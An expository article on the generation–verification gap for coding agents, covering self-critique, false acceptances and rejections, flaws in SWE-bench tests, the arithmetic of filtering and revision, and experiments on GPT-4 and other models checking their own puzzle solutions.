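# The generation–verification gap for code and agent tasks

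## What it means to generate and to verify a solution

Given a programming problem, a language model can write a program to solve it, and it can also read a program and judge whether it works. The generation–verification gap is the gain in accuracy from keeping only the candidates that a verifier accepts, compared with using the model's output unfiltered. Researchers have reason to expect a gain because some problems are easier to check than to solve. A completed sudoku, for example, takes a minute to check but may take an hour to fill in, and computer scientists have long had a theory of such problems. It is less clear whether language models also find checking easier than solving. The question matters most for agents that work unattended, because they have to decide for themselves when a task is finished.

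### One task, from request to "done"

Django, a Python framework for building websites, once had a small bug that let usernames end with a line break, even though they may contain only letters, digits and a few symbols. The pattern that checked usernames ended in a dollar sign, which in Python matches the end of a text but also the spot just before a final line break. The fix replaces the dollar sign with `\Z`, which matches only the very end. It makes this change in two places because Django has separate validators for ASCII and Unicode usernames. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reproduces both the bug report and the fix.

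The complaint could go to a coding agent, a language model that works in a loop, reading and editing files in a code repository and running commands. The software around the model, called its scaffold, runs each command and adds the result to the model's next prompt. In a typical run described by Anthropic, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, looked through the repository, wrote a short script that reproduced the bug, edited the source code, reran the script and submitted. That took 12 steps, while some other tasks took more than a hundred. For the username bug, such a script might pass "alice" plus a line break to the validator and print whether the name gets through.

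The model acts as the generator when it writes the change, which is a candidate solution. The verifier is whatever judges the candidate, such as the same model on a second reading or the script. If the agent fixes and tests only the ASCII validator, all its checks may pass while half the bug remains.

A benchmark catches this kind of mistake with tests that are hidden from the agent and run only on its final change. The resolve rate is the share of tasks on which that change passes all the hidden tests. Anthropic noticed that its model, which couldn't see these tests, often thought it had succeeded at a task it had failed.

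### Where a verdict comes from

Self-critique is the form of verification that takes the fewest resources. The model judges or revises its own answer with no information from outside the model. Whatever made it overlook the Unicode validator while writing may well make it do so again while rereading.

A different model can do the reading instead. It may have knowledge that the generator lacks, but it still works from the text alone, without evidence of how the program behaves. Different models may also make the same mistakes. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) found that a third of the wrong answers on one mathematics benchmark were marked correct by at least six of eight model judges.

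Running the program yields another kind of evidence, execution feedback, which includes test results, error messages, printed values or program states. When the model has written the tests itself, execution shows what the program does, but the model has decided what it should do. A model that misreads the request can write the same mistake into both the program and the test, and the test will pass. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a wrong expectation in an agent's own test can also misdirect the repair. The repository's existing tests reflect the intentions of the human developers who wrote them, but they predate the fix, so they are better at showing that a change has broken something than that it has fixed the bug.

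Oracle tests are supplied with the task, and an experiment treats them as the standard of correctness. Running them shows both what the program does and what it should do. An agent doing real work seldom has them. For this reason, the survey *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) classes correction that uses ground-truth answers as unrealistic. An experiment that lets an agent retry until the oracle tests pass can show how well the agent uses good feedback, but not whether it could have noticed the error alone.

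A sound verifier never accepts a solution that is wrong under a stated definition of "correct". *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) uses several sound verifiers. In one of its puzzles, every point of a network must be given a colour so that no two linked points match. The verifier is a few lines of Python that check each link in turn, and it also accepts every correct solution. Everyday programming rarely has such an exact definition of correctness. Test suites check a program's behaviour on a limited number of inputs, and the program can be wrong on all the others.

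### Two ways to be wrong

*VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark on which agents write checking programs, requires a verifier to accept valid solutions, including ones that differ from the expected solution, and to reject invalid ones. A verifier can therefore fail by accepting a wrong program (false acceptance) or by rejecting a correct one (false rejection).

| | Verifier accepts | Verifier rejects | Total |
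|---|---|---|---|
| Correct programs | 3 | 1 (false rejection) | 4 |
| Wrong programs | 2 (false acceptances) | 4 | 6 |
| Total | 5 | 5 | 10 |

The true acceptance rate is the share of correct programs that the verifier accepts, here three of four, or 75%. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong programs that it accepts, here two of six, or 33%. Most papers call these the true positive rate and the false positive rate, and call a false rejection a false negative.

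### Three questions that are easy to confuse

In the table, the model's judgments are right more often than its solutions. Seven of the ten verdicts are right, compared with four of the ten programs.

Filtering by those judgments also raises accuracy, since three of the five accepted programs work, which is 60% compared with 40% for the unfiltered output. But whether the verifier is right more often than the generator doesn't determine whether filtering helps. A verifier that rejects all ten programs is right six times out of ten, still more often than the generator, but leaves nothing to submit. Suppose instead that nine of the generator's ten programs work, and the verifier rejects the bad one along with three good ones. It is right only seven times out of ten, less often than the generator, but every program it accepts works. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues,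 2025) measures the solver's accuracy, the verifier's accuracy and the gain from filtering separately.

Revising a program after judging it may not raise accuracy, because revision requires more than a yes-or-no verdict. The model has to find the fault and fix it without breaking the parts that worked. Stechly and colleagues note that in such a loop one model acts as guesser, verifier and critic, and failing in any of these roles can ruin the result. Whether revision helps also depends on the comparison, since a revised program may be better than the first draft but no better than a fresh attempt made with the same compute. The simplest alternative is blind resampling, which gives the model the original prompt again without showing it the failed attempt. Kamoi and colleagues complain that studies often fail to say whether they are testing for improvement over the first answer or over other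 methods, and so run experiments that cannot answer their intended question.

### Why the stopping rule matters

If an agent draws candidates like the ten above one at a time and stops at the first one the verifier accepts, it will finish with a correct program 60% of the time in the long run, because three of the five accepted programs are correct. A false rejection only makes the agent try again, but a false acceptance ends the work with a wrong program marked "done". Eliminating the verifier's one false rejection would therefore raise the success rate only to 67% (four of six), while eliminating its two false acceptances would raise it to 100%.

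Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) argue in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* that more attempts can make up for correct programs the verifier wrongly rejected, but cannot lower the chance that an accepted program is wrong. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?* (2023), a loop ran until the model approved its own plan or 15 rounds had passed. The model approved 92 of the 100 final plans, but 38 of those 92 were invalid.

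An agent that keeps revising has the opposite weakness. Suppose it reviews its program for five rounds regardless of the verdicts, and rewrites it after every rejection. A false rejection then makes it rewrite a working program to fix a fault that does not exist. With the verifier in the table, a correct program has a three-in-four chance of passing one review. If the verdicts were independent, it would have less than a one-in-four chance of passing all five. Real verdicts on the same program tend to repeat, so the loss would probably be smaller, but each extra round is still another chance to lose a correct program. False rejections can also do harm when the agent stops at the first approval. Stechly and colleagues used such a loop and attributed much of the harm from GPT-4's self-critique to its rejections of valid solutions.

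### SWE-bench and its known faults

Much of the evidence on coding agents comes from one family of benchmarks. *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) contains 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories. Each task pairs a GitHub issue (a bug report or feature request) with the code as it was before developers addressed the issue. The hidden tests come from the developers' change. At least one must fail before that change and pass after it, and others check that existing features still work. A task counts as resolved if the agent's change applies cleanly and all the tests pass.

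Some of these tasks were unfair because their descriptions were vague or their tests accepted only one particular solution. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented a subset of 500 tasks. Software engineers chose them from 1,699 candidates, with three engineers reviewing each task. SWE-bench Verified then became the standard measure of coding agents.

In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified. One of its two reasons was that the tests still rejected correct solutions. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that its model o3 failed to solve consistently over 64 runs, and found serious faults in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them. In 35.5% of the audited tasks, the tests required implementation details that the description left open. For example, one set of tests imports a function named `get_annotation`, a name that isn't in the description,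 so a correct fix that uses any other name crashes at the import. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked for. The flawed tasks come to about 82, or 16% of the benchmark. OpenAI audited only tasks that gave o3 trouble, so the rate for the rest could be quite different.

OpenAI's other reason was contamination, meaning that models had been trained on the tasks and their solutions. OpenAI probed models from three companies, and all of them could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. For the username bug, Gemini 3 Flash was given only the task's identifier and produced the description and the exact fix in both validators.

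OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. In *SWE-Bench Pro*, Deng, Da and colleagues (2025) had assembled 1,865 harder tasks from 41 repositories, with reference solutions averaging 107 lines across four files. They released 731 tasks and kept the rest private, including 276 from startups' proprietary code. To reduce false rejections, they added a list of requirements to each task and, where needed, the function and class names that the tests expect.

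This helped less than they had hoped. Within eight months the best pass rate on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI later audited the public tasks in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, estimated that about 30% were broken, and withdrew its recommendation. Some tests were again too strict. One requires two spaces at the start of a line where the task description shows one. Other tests accepted incomplete fixes.

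Hidden tests are themselves a verifier, and they produce both false acceptances and false rejections. METR (2026), a research group that evaluates AI models, looked for false acceptances by asking four maintainers of SWE-bench Verified repositories to review 296 changes written by AI agents. About half of the changes that passed the tests were not fit to merge, even after METR adjusted for the fact that the maintainers also rejected some of the original human fixes. Fitness to merge is a broader standard than correctness. Some objections concerned style, but others were that the change did not fix the issue or broke other code. The maintainers also reviewed a few changes that had failed the tests, and METR found valid ones for only 1 of 27 issues. The difference from OpenAI's 59.4% is probably due largely to selection, since unfair tests are concentrated among the tasks that a strong model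 repeatedly fails.

These faults complicate research on self-checking. When an agent reports success but the hidden tests fail, the agent has usually made a mistake, but sometimes the tests are wrong. This is less of a problem for a study that compares two set-ups of one model on the same tasks, because both set-ups face the same bad tests. Contamination is harder to account for, because a model that has already seen a fix in training gains little from checking it. An experiment on familiar tasks may therefore understate how much checking helps on new ones.

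## Theory: when checking is easier and when it helps

The oldest reason to expect checking to be easier than solving comes from complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem takes grows with its size. The theory shows that some problems have an easy check, but not that a language model performs that check well. Simple arithmetic shows how good the model's verdicts must be to help. The threshold depends on whether the model discards or revises the work it rejects.

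### The complexity argument

In one puzzle, each point in a network must be coloured so that no two linked points match. With 50 points and three colours, there are 3^50 possible colourings, or about 7 × 10^23. But 50 points have at most 1,225 links between them, so a program can check a proposed colouring in one short pass over the links.

Computer scientists place a problem in the class NP if a computer can check a proposed solution in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Stechly and colleagues, explaining why they chose graph colouring, note that it is NP-complete, which means that a fast method for solving it would give a fast method for every problem in NP. Most computer scientists believe that no such method exists, and so that P, the class of problems a computer can solve quickly, does not equal NP. If they are right, finding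 a colouring is harder than checking one, and the difference grows with the size of the network.

This concerns the hardest cases as networks get large, and many networks are easy to colour. The 100 networks that Stechly and colleagues gave to GPT-4 were small enough for them to work out beforehand the fewest colours each one needed. The easy check also works only for confirming a proposed colouring. There is no known way, in general, to quickly confirm that three colours are *not* enough for a network.

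### Why programs are harder to check

Calling a program correct is more like that negative claim, because it means that no input makes the program fail. One failing input refutes it, but passing tests prove it only if they cover every possible input, and a function of two 32-bit integers has about 1.8 × 10^19 of them.

Rice's theorem (1953) states that if some programs have a certain behavior and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide for every program whether it has that behavior. For example, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it sorts every list correctly. The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) cites the theorem in arguing that a perfect verifier for coding agents is not a realistic target. But the theorem only rules out a single procedure that works on every program. An agent usually has to check just one program, which it could even have written to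 be easier to check. Languages such as Dafny and Lean let a computer check a proof that a particular program meets its specification.

Most programmers rely on tests instead, and tests cover only some inputs. One task in HumanEval, a benchmark of short Python problems, asks for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl and colleagues show a model's solution that also rounds every number down to an integer, so that 2.5 becomes 2. The solution passed the benchmark's original tests, which contained only integers, but failed an extended set that included decimals.

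A proof covers all inputs, but it shows only that the code meets the written specification. If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order, a function that always returns an empty list satisfies it, and a proof checker will rightly accept the proof. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) therefore argues that whether a proof checker accepts a proof and whether the specification is faithful are separate properties, which a single "verified" score conflates.

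Requests to coding agents seldom come with a specification. According to *The Verification Horizon*, people often can't say everything they expect until they see a result that violates it, so tests only approximate what they want. The Qwen Team even claims that for coding agents, checking has become harder than producing. Another HumanEval task asks for a function that removes the strings of odd length from a list and sorts the rest. Some solutions stop with an error when the list is empty, while the extended tests expect an empty list back. Stroebl and colleagues give this as an example of an ambiguous task. Rereading or running the program can't settle what should happen, because that depends on what the person asking wanted.

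### Wei's asymmetry, and an objection

Jason Wei's *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), an essay by an AI researcher, makes a looser version of the argument by comparing the effort of solving a problem with the effort of checking a solution. A crossword takes much longer to solve than to check, while adding two 900-digit numbers takes about as long to check as to do. Some things take longer to check than to propose. For example, it would take years to find out whether a diet of bison and broccoli is healthy, but recommending one is easy.

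Wei's comparison includes some programming tasks that are easier to check than to do and others that are not. Building a site like Instagram takes a team of engineers years, but a layperson can quickly see whether it works. For some data-processing programs, following someone else's code takes as long as writing your own. The Instagram example seems to overstate how easy checking is, since a quick visit shows that pages load but not that the site is secure or never loses a photo. Much of a coding agent's work is probably closer to the data-processing case.

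Wei adds that preparation can make checking easier. With an answer key, anyone can mark a competition problem, and with enough test cases, a computer can judge a program in seconds. But when the agent must write the tests itself, the difficulty of verification includes the work of writing them and the risk of getting them wrong.

Wei derives a "verifier's law" from this asymmetry: the easier a task is to verify, the easier it is to train AI to solve it. Training is easier when people agree on what counts as a good solution, checking is fast, many solutions can be checked at once, the result of the check closely matches solution quality, and solutions can be ranked rather than only passed or failed. The law concerns training against a check outside the model, so it gives no reason to think that the trained model will itself be a good judge. Training that rewards only solving might even improve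 solving more than judging.

Stechly and colleagues object to applying the complexity argument to language models. They argue that, to the extent that a model is doing "approximate retrieval", producing text that resembles what it saw in training, the complexity of a problem should not affect how well the model does. A model that has seen many solved puzzles of some kind but few careful checks of wrong solutions could be worse at checking solutions than at producing them, even though checking is easier for an algorithm. They designed their planning and puzzle experiments with GPT-4 to test this.

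One reply to this objection comes from the theory of neural networks. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning*, cite earlier work suggesting that a shallow version of the transformer, the type of network behind language models, can often verify answers, while long-range planning and generation need more computation. That makes good checking possible for a model of modest size, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces it. The objection therefore seems right about checking, which helps only if the model actually does it, but not about solving. Complexity theory still limits what a model can solve, because retrieval offers no low-computation way to solve large, unfamiliar instances of a problem that is hard for every method.

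### A model that recognises routes it cannot find

At least one small model has learned to recognise solutions without learning to produce them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) showed this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Finding such a route is NP-complete, but checking one takes a single pass along it.

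A language model can be trained to act as a judge without adding anything to it. Its score for an answer is β ln(π/π₀), where π is the probability the trained model gives the answer, π₀ is the probability the model gave it before this training, and β is a constant. A high score means that training has made the answer more likely. Because the same probabilities govern both judging and writing, it might seem that such a judge can recognise right answers only if it has learned to write them.

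Razin and colleagues prove that this is wrong. The judge can score every right answer above every wrong one by a margin δ even if training has multiplied the total probability of right answers by no more than exp(δ/β). This is possible because the score depends on the ratio of an answer's probability after training to its probability before. If training raises the chance of a right answer from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the thousandfold increase can give that answer a clearly higher score, but the model will still almost never write it.

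In the experiment, Pythia-1B, a model with a billion parameters, was trained on 1,000 networks of ten points, each with one valid route and one invalid one. On 200 new networks, the trained model scored the valid route higher 99.3% of the time. But when it had one attempt to write a route for each training and test network, it never produced a valid one.

So a single network can be better at recognising a correct route than at producing one. This setting is still far from a general model reviewing a program. The model had 1,000 labelled examples of exactly this task, and it ranked two routes against each other, which doesn't require a threshold for accepting one. The wrong routes may also have been much easier to reject than a plausible program with one subtle bug. Networks built to the paper's recipe have on average 17 of the 45 possible links, so if the wrong routes were random orderings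 of the points, a typical one used about six links that didn't exist.

### How much filtering gains

For a general model, then, the gap has to be measured. Song, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, define it for a generator *f* and a verifier *g* as

gap(*f*, *g*) = J(*f* reweighted by *g*) − J(*f*)

where J is the average quality of the output. If the verifier only accepts or rejects, reweighting means dropping what it rejects, and the gap is simply the gain in accuracy from filtering.

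Their example is a word problem about how much Weng earns for 50 minutes of babysitting at $12 an hour. Three of five sampled answers give the right amount, $10, so accuracy is 60%. The verifier accepts two of these but rejects the third, judging its first step to be wrong. It also rejects an answer of $6 and accepts an answer of $8 that includes an invented $2 bonus. Two of the three accepted answers are right, which is 66.7%, so the gap is 6.7 percentage points.

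The general formula follows from counting. Let *p* be the generator's accuracy, A the true acceptance rate and F the false acceptance rate. A share *p*A of all candidates is right and accepted, and a share (1 − *p*)F is wrong and accepted. The accuracy of accepted work is therefore

*p*A / (*p*A + (1 − *p*)F)

This exceeds *p* when A is greater than *p*A + (1 − *p*)F, the verifier's overall acceptance rate. Subtracting *p*A from both sides gives (1 − *p*)A > (1 − *p*)F, which simplifies to A > F, so filtering helps if and only if the verifier accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025), a paper on choosing among generated actions, proves the same condition in another form, that the verifier's accuracy on good actions plus its accuracy on bad ones must exceed 1.

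This condition is easy to meet. Even a verifier that accepts only 10% of right programs meets it comfortably if it accepts just 1% of wrong ones. Filtering multiplies the odds, meaning the number of right answers for each wrong one, by A/F. In the babysitting example, A is 2/3 and F is 1/2, so odds of 3 to 2 become 2 to 1.

The same verifier can thus produce very different gaps, depending on the generator's accuracy. With A = 0.90 and F = 0.30, it triples the odds that an answer is correct, which raises accuracy from 10% to 25%, from 50% to 75%, or from 95% to 98%. Because accurate generators have less room to improve, Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides the gain on each problem by the distance to a perfect score. A small gap isn't necessarily a bad sign, because the generator may have become about as good as its verifier. Feng and colleagues had three small models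 answer mathematics problems in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and trained each model on its own answers. Accuracy rose by 2 to 4 points while the average gap shrank by 26–40%.

### The ceiling on retrying

An agent usually wants one program it can submit, so it may keep trying until the verifier accepts something. Suppose that every try has the same chances and let *s* = *p*A + (1 − *p*)F be the chance that the verifier accepts. The probability of having submitted a right answer within N tries, as Iyengar derives, is

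(*p*A/*s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)^N)

The first factor is the accuracy of accepted work, which does not depend on N. The second is the chance that the verifier has accepted at least one try, which approaches 1 as N grows. With the babysitting figures, the success rate is 40% with one try, 56% with two and 62% with three, and it never exceeds 66.7%. One try does worse than the unfiltered 60% because a rejection leaves nothing to submit.

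Lu and colleagues checked how well this limit describes real models, using 144 solver–verifier pairs and up to ten tries per problem. The predicted gain correlated with the actual gain. The correlation was stronger at ten tries than at three, as expected, since the formula assumes unlimited retries.

Stroebl and colleagues point out that a weak model can't catch up with a strong one, however often it retries, if its accepted answers are right less often than the strong model's first attempts. They found such cases on HumanEval and MBPP, another benchmark of simple programs, by filtering programs with the original tests and then running the extended tests on those that passed. The weaker the model, the more often its passing programs were wrong. The odds formula partly explains this, because a lower *p* gives a lower ceiling even with an equally good verifier.

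In practice, a model is more likely to solve some tasks than others, so a program that passes the tests only after several failed attempts is less likely to be right. Stroebl and colleagues model this with figures based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. Each attempt has an 87% chance of being right on 58% of tasks, and a 13% chance on the other 42%, the hard tasks. The tests accept every right program and a quarter of the wrong ones. A program that passes on the first try is right 84% of the time. Of the tasks that reach a third try, 97% are hard, and a program that passes on that try is right only 42% of the time.

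In this model, an agent that tries once solves 56% of the tasks, submits a wrong program on 11% and leaves a third unanswered. An agent that retries until it gets a pass solves 72% and submits a wrong program on the other 28%. If a wrong submission loses as much as a right one gains, the best policy is to give up after two tries. In this model, an agent has good reason to doubt a pass that comes after many failures.

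Asking the verifier again may not raise the ceiling. Suppose a model judge accepts any right program 90% of the time and any wrong one 60% of the time, independently on each reading. A majority vote over many readings will then accept nearly everything, since both rates are above one half. Iyengar shows that voting lowers the ceiling exactly when it raises false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. Requiring three acceptances out of three would do better here. If half the programs are right, 77% of the programs accepted under this rule would be right, compared with 60% after a single reading. Real readings of the same program are not fully independent, so the improvement would be smaller.

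### When revision does more harm than good

Many agents don't discard a rejected program but try to repair it. Two more numbers then matter: *g*, the chance that revision fixes a wrong answer, and *h*, the chance that it breaks a right one. Accepted answers stay as they are. A share (1 − *p*)(1 − F) of all answers is wrong and rejected, and revision fixes a fraction *g* of these. A share *p*(1 − A) is right and rejected, and revision breaks a fraction *h*. One round therefore changes accuracy by

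(1 − *p*)(1 − F)*g* − *p*(1 − A)*h*

Take a fairly good generator, with *p* = 0.80, and a verifier with A = 0.85 and F = 0.50. Let revision fix a fifth of the wrong programs it touches (*g* = 0.20) and break half of the right ones (*h* = 0.50). For 1,000 programs:

| | At first | Accepted | Rejected | Right after revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right programs | 800 | 680 | 120 | 740 |
| Wrong programs | 200 | 100 | 100 | 20 |
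| Total | 1,000 | 780 | 220 | 760 |

Of the 780 programs the verifier accepts, 680 (87%) are correct, so it is useful as a filter. But revising the rejected programs fixes 20 and breaks 60, which lowers overall accuracy from 80% to 76%. More than half of the rejected programs were already correct, because there were so many correct programs in the first place. To break even with everything else unchanged, the verifier would have to reject only 5% of correct programs instead of 15%.

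Blind resampling does better with the same verdicts. A fresh attempt is right with probability *p* regardless of the rejected one, so *g* becomes *p*, *h* becomes 1 − *p*, and the change simplifies to *p*(1 − *p*)(A − F), which is positive whenever A exceeds F. In the example, resampling raises accuracy to 85.6% if all the tasks are equally hard. If they aren't, the gain is likely to be smaller, because fresh attempts at tasks the model rarely solves will mostly fail too.

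Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, uses a version of the revision formula that combines verdict and repair into two rates. Recovery is the share of wrong answers that end up right, and harm is the share of right answers that end up wrong. Revision improves accuracy only if recovery divided by harm exceeds *p*/(1 − *p*), where *p* is the initial accuracy. At 90% initial accuracy, the ratio must be above nine, as *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) also points out. In the worked example, recovery is 10% and harm is 7.5%, so the ratio is 1.3, but it would have to exceed 4 for revision to help.

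Two of Zhang's results show how much the starting accuracy matters. Llama-3.1-70B, answering yes-or-no questions about short texts, corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 5.4% of its right ones. Its accuracy still fell by 1.1 points, because 89% of its answers had been right at the start. The smaller Llama-3.1-8B, on school mathematics problems, also corrected 35% of its wrong answers and spoiled 19% of its right ones, but its accuracy rose by 25.5 points from a starting level of 17%. That model normally does far better on such problems, so some of its corrections may have fixed the format of an answer rather than the reasoning.

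Revision is probably less likely to fix a wrong program than a wrong yes-or-no answer. Changing a wrong "yes" always gives the right answer, but a rewritten program can be wrong in a new way, which keeps *g* low. A high true acceptance rate protects an agent from losing right solutions. With a sound verifier that also accepts every right solution, A is 1 and F is 0, so the loss term is zero and revision can only help, by (1 − *p*)*g*.

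## Experiments on self-critique without outside feedback

According to the revision formula, self-critique helps only if a model often fixes its wrong answers and either rarely rejects its right ones or rarely makes them wrong when it revises them. Researchers began measuring this in 2023, and at first they found that models often ended up with worse answers after reviewing them. Those results came from GPT-4 and other models of that time, and are now out of date. Newer models gain a lot from self-critique on puzzles with explicit rules, but much less on other questions. Few of the experiments involve code.

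### Gains that came from the answer key

Early optimism about self-critique came from methods such as Reflexion and RCI, in which models scored higher after criticising and revising their own answers. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) pointed out that these methods used the correct answers (oracle labels) to decide when to stop revising. The models therefore revised only wrong answers and could not turn a right answer into a wrong one.

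Huang and colleagues ran the experiment with and without the labels. The model answered a question, received the instruction "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", and then had to improve its answer based on what it found. It did this at most twice. Two of the tests were GSM8K, which contains school math problems, and CommonSenseQA, which contains multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge.

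| Accuracy | First answer | After two rounds, no labels | With oracle labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

The sharp drop in GPT-3.5's accuracy on CommonSenseQA is probably due largely to the prompt, which implies that the first answer has a problem, and to wrong options that look plausible on a second reading. The gain with labels means little on this test either. As Stechly and colleagues note, anyone who is told when an answer is wrong can solve a multiple-choice question by never repeating a rejected option.

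A more neutral prompt lowered accuracy less. When Huang and colleagues asked GPT-4-Turbo to verify whether its answer was correct and explain why, its GSM8K accuracy fell from 91.5% to 91.0%, a difference of one question in 200. None of the prompts they tried improved accuracy.

Huang and colleagues traced another reported improvement to a weak first prompt. The task was to write a text using 20 to 30 given words, but the original prompt didn't clearly say that all of them must be included. The review prompt then asked the model to look for missing words. When the first prompt stated the requirement, GPT-3.5 covered 82% of the words in its first attempt, and self-correction lowered this to 75%. A coding agent could likewise seem to improve through self-critique if its review prompt listed requirements that the original request left out.

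### Finding an error and fixing it

A model that fails to correct itself may be unable to find its error or unable to fix it. Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023), in *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, tested the two abilities separately. They collected 2,186 solutions that Google's PaLM 2 had written step by step for five kinds of small puzzle, such as sorting words alphabetically, and labelled the first wrong step in each. For four of the five kinds, people with no special expertise did the labelling, yet they agreed almost perfectly.

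GPT-4 was the best of five models at finding the errors, but it named the right step, or correctly reported that there was no mistake, in only 52.9% of cases. Asking models about each step separately, with written reasoning, made them much more likely to report a mistake in a solution that had none, because each extra question was another chance for a false alarm.

In a test of error correction, PaLM 2 was given the location of its first mistake, replaced that step with a different one and continued from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected 18–44% of the wrong answers and made 0–11% of the right ones wrong (a solution can contain a mistake and still end in the right answer). Restarting from a randomly chosen step corrected only 5–22% of the wrong answers and made 7–16% of the right ones wrong.

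Knowing the location of the error therefore helped, but PaLM 2 used it only to discard the faulty step and generate another, without reading any criticism of its work. This is closer to blind resampling from the middle of a solution than to a programmer repairing a bug, so "correct" overstates what the model did. Even with this help, the starting accuracy mattered. Tyen and colleagues calculate that on a puzzle about people swapping objects, the procedure would raise an accuracy of 50% to 68.6% but lower an accuracy of 99% to 92.8%.

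### GPT-4 as judge of its own puzzles

Stechly and colleagues gave GPT-4 more rounds and harder puzzles, with 100 instances of each kind. GPT-4 proposed a solution, then judged and criticised it in a separate query. If it found fault, the criticism and all the earlier attempts went into a new prompt. The loop ended when GPT-4 approved a solution or after 15 rounds.

Besides graph colouring, the puzzles included Blocksworld, in which the model must plan a series of moves to rearrange stacks of blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld, the same puzzle with its terms disguised. They also included the Game of 24, in which the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. For comparison, the researchers replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of a sound verifier that returned only "right" or "wrong". They also tried blind resampling, using the sound verifier to pick out any correct solution,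 and a majority vote among 15 answers, which needs no verifier.

| Puzzles solved | One answer | Self-critique | Sound verifier, right or wrong only | 25 blind resamples with sound verifier | Majority of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 44% | 14% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 72% | 42% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 14% | 4% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 42% | 6% |

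False rejections explain the fall in accuracy on graph colouring. In a separate test on 500 colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones. At that rate, it would accept fewer than one of its 16 correct first answers. Any correct colouring from a later round was just as likely to be rejected, so most runs continued to the limit and ended with whatever colouring came last. GPT-4 accepted 4.2% of correct colourings and 6.5% of wrong ones, so even keeping only the colourings it accepted would have lowered accuracy. It usually erred by claiming that two points of the same colour were linked when they were not. It invented links in its comments on 72 of 100 colourings known to be correct.

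Blocksworld is an exception. GPT-4 approved 53 of the 55 correct plans it generated there, and self-critique raised accuracy by 15 points. Right-or-wrong feedback from a sound verifier raised it by 20 points. Majority voting, the only comparison in the table that an agent could use without a verifier, added just two.

The paper's appendix contains a second exception. When Stechly and colleagues asked GPT-4 to reason step by step before giving its verdict, self-critique solved 32% of the Game of 24 puzzles instead of 3%. False rejections fell from 20.7% to 4.3%, and false acceptances from 10.4% to 0.2%. The verdicts needed 17 times as much output, but with this change GPT-4, a model from 2023, judged its own arithmetic well. The same change did not help with graph colouring, where GPT-4 still rejected 60% of right answers and the score fell to zero.

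Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit in such loops comes from many guesses and a sound verifier, and that the content of the feedback matters little. The resampling results support this on most of the puzzles. But accurate criticism evidently helped on Blocksworld, where a verifier that identified the first faulty move raised accuracy to 87%, compared with 72% from 25 resamples.

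### Two false acceptance rates for Blocksworld

A year earlier, the same research group had published a much higher false-positive rate for GPT-4. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, GPT-4 accepted 38 of 45 wrong Blocksworld plans (84%), compared with 64 of 345 (18.6%) in the 2024 paper.

The 84% false acceptance rate is the share of wrong final plans that GPT-4 had approved. It leaves out wrong plans that GPT-4 caught and that were replaced earlier in a run. Runs usually ended because GPT-4 approved a plan, and if every run had ended that way, the rate would have been 100% however good GPT-4 was at judging plans. The 84% therefore doesn't measure how often GPT-4 approves the wrong plans it checks.

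The second figure has the opposite bias. The researchers constructed 300 of the 345 wrong plans themselves, and many were easy to reject. GPT-4 turned down all 100 random plans and 98 of 100 that ran properly but missed the goal. Of the 45 wrong plans that GPT-4 had written itself, it accepted 17, or 38%. (The breakdown by type of plan adds up to 49 false acceptances rather than 64, so the overall rate may be nearer 14%.)

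The prompts differed too. The 2023 prompt left the form of the feedback open, while the 2024 one required a fixed format. In the later test, 55 of GPT-4's own plans were right and 45 were wrong. The final plans from the earlier loop split the same way, so they may be the same plans judged again. If so, even 38% is probably higher than the rate at which GPT-4 accepted its wrong drafts, because it had already accepted most of those 45 plans once.

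### Where self-critique now helps

*Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) returned to Blocksworld with later models and a more demanding check. The model had to go through its plan one action at a time. For each action, it had to look up the conditions that must hold, check whether they did, and write down the new state of the blocks. In one example, the plan was to put block 3 on block 2 and later pick up block 2. When it checked the later step, the model detected that block 2 was no longer free.

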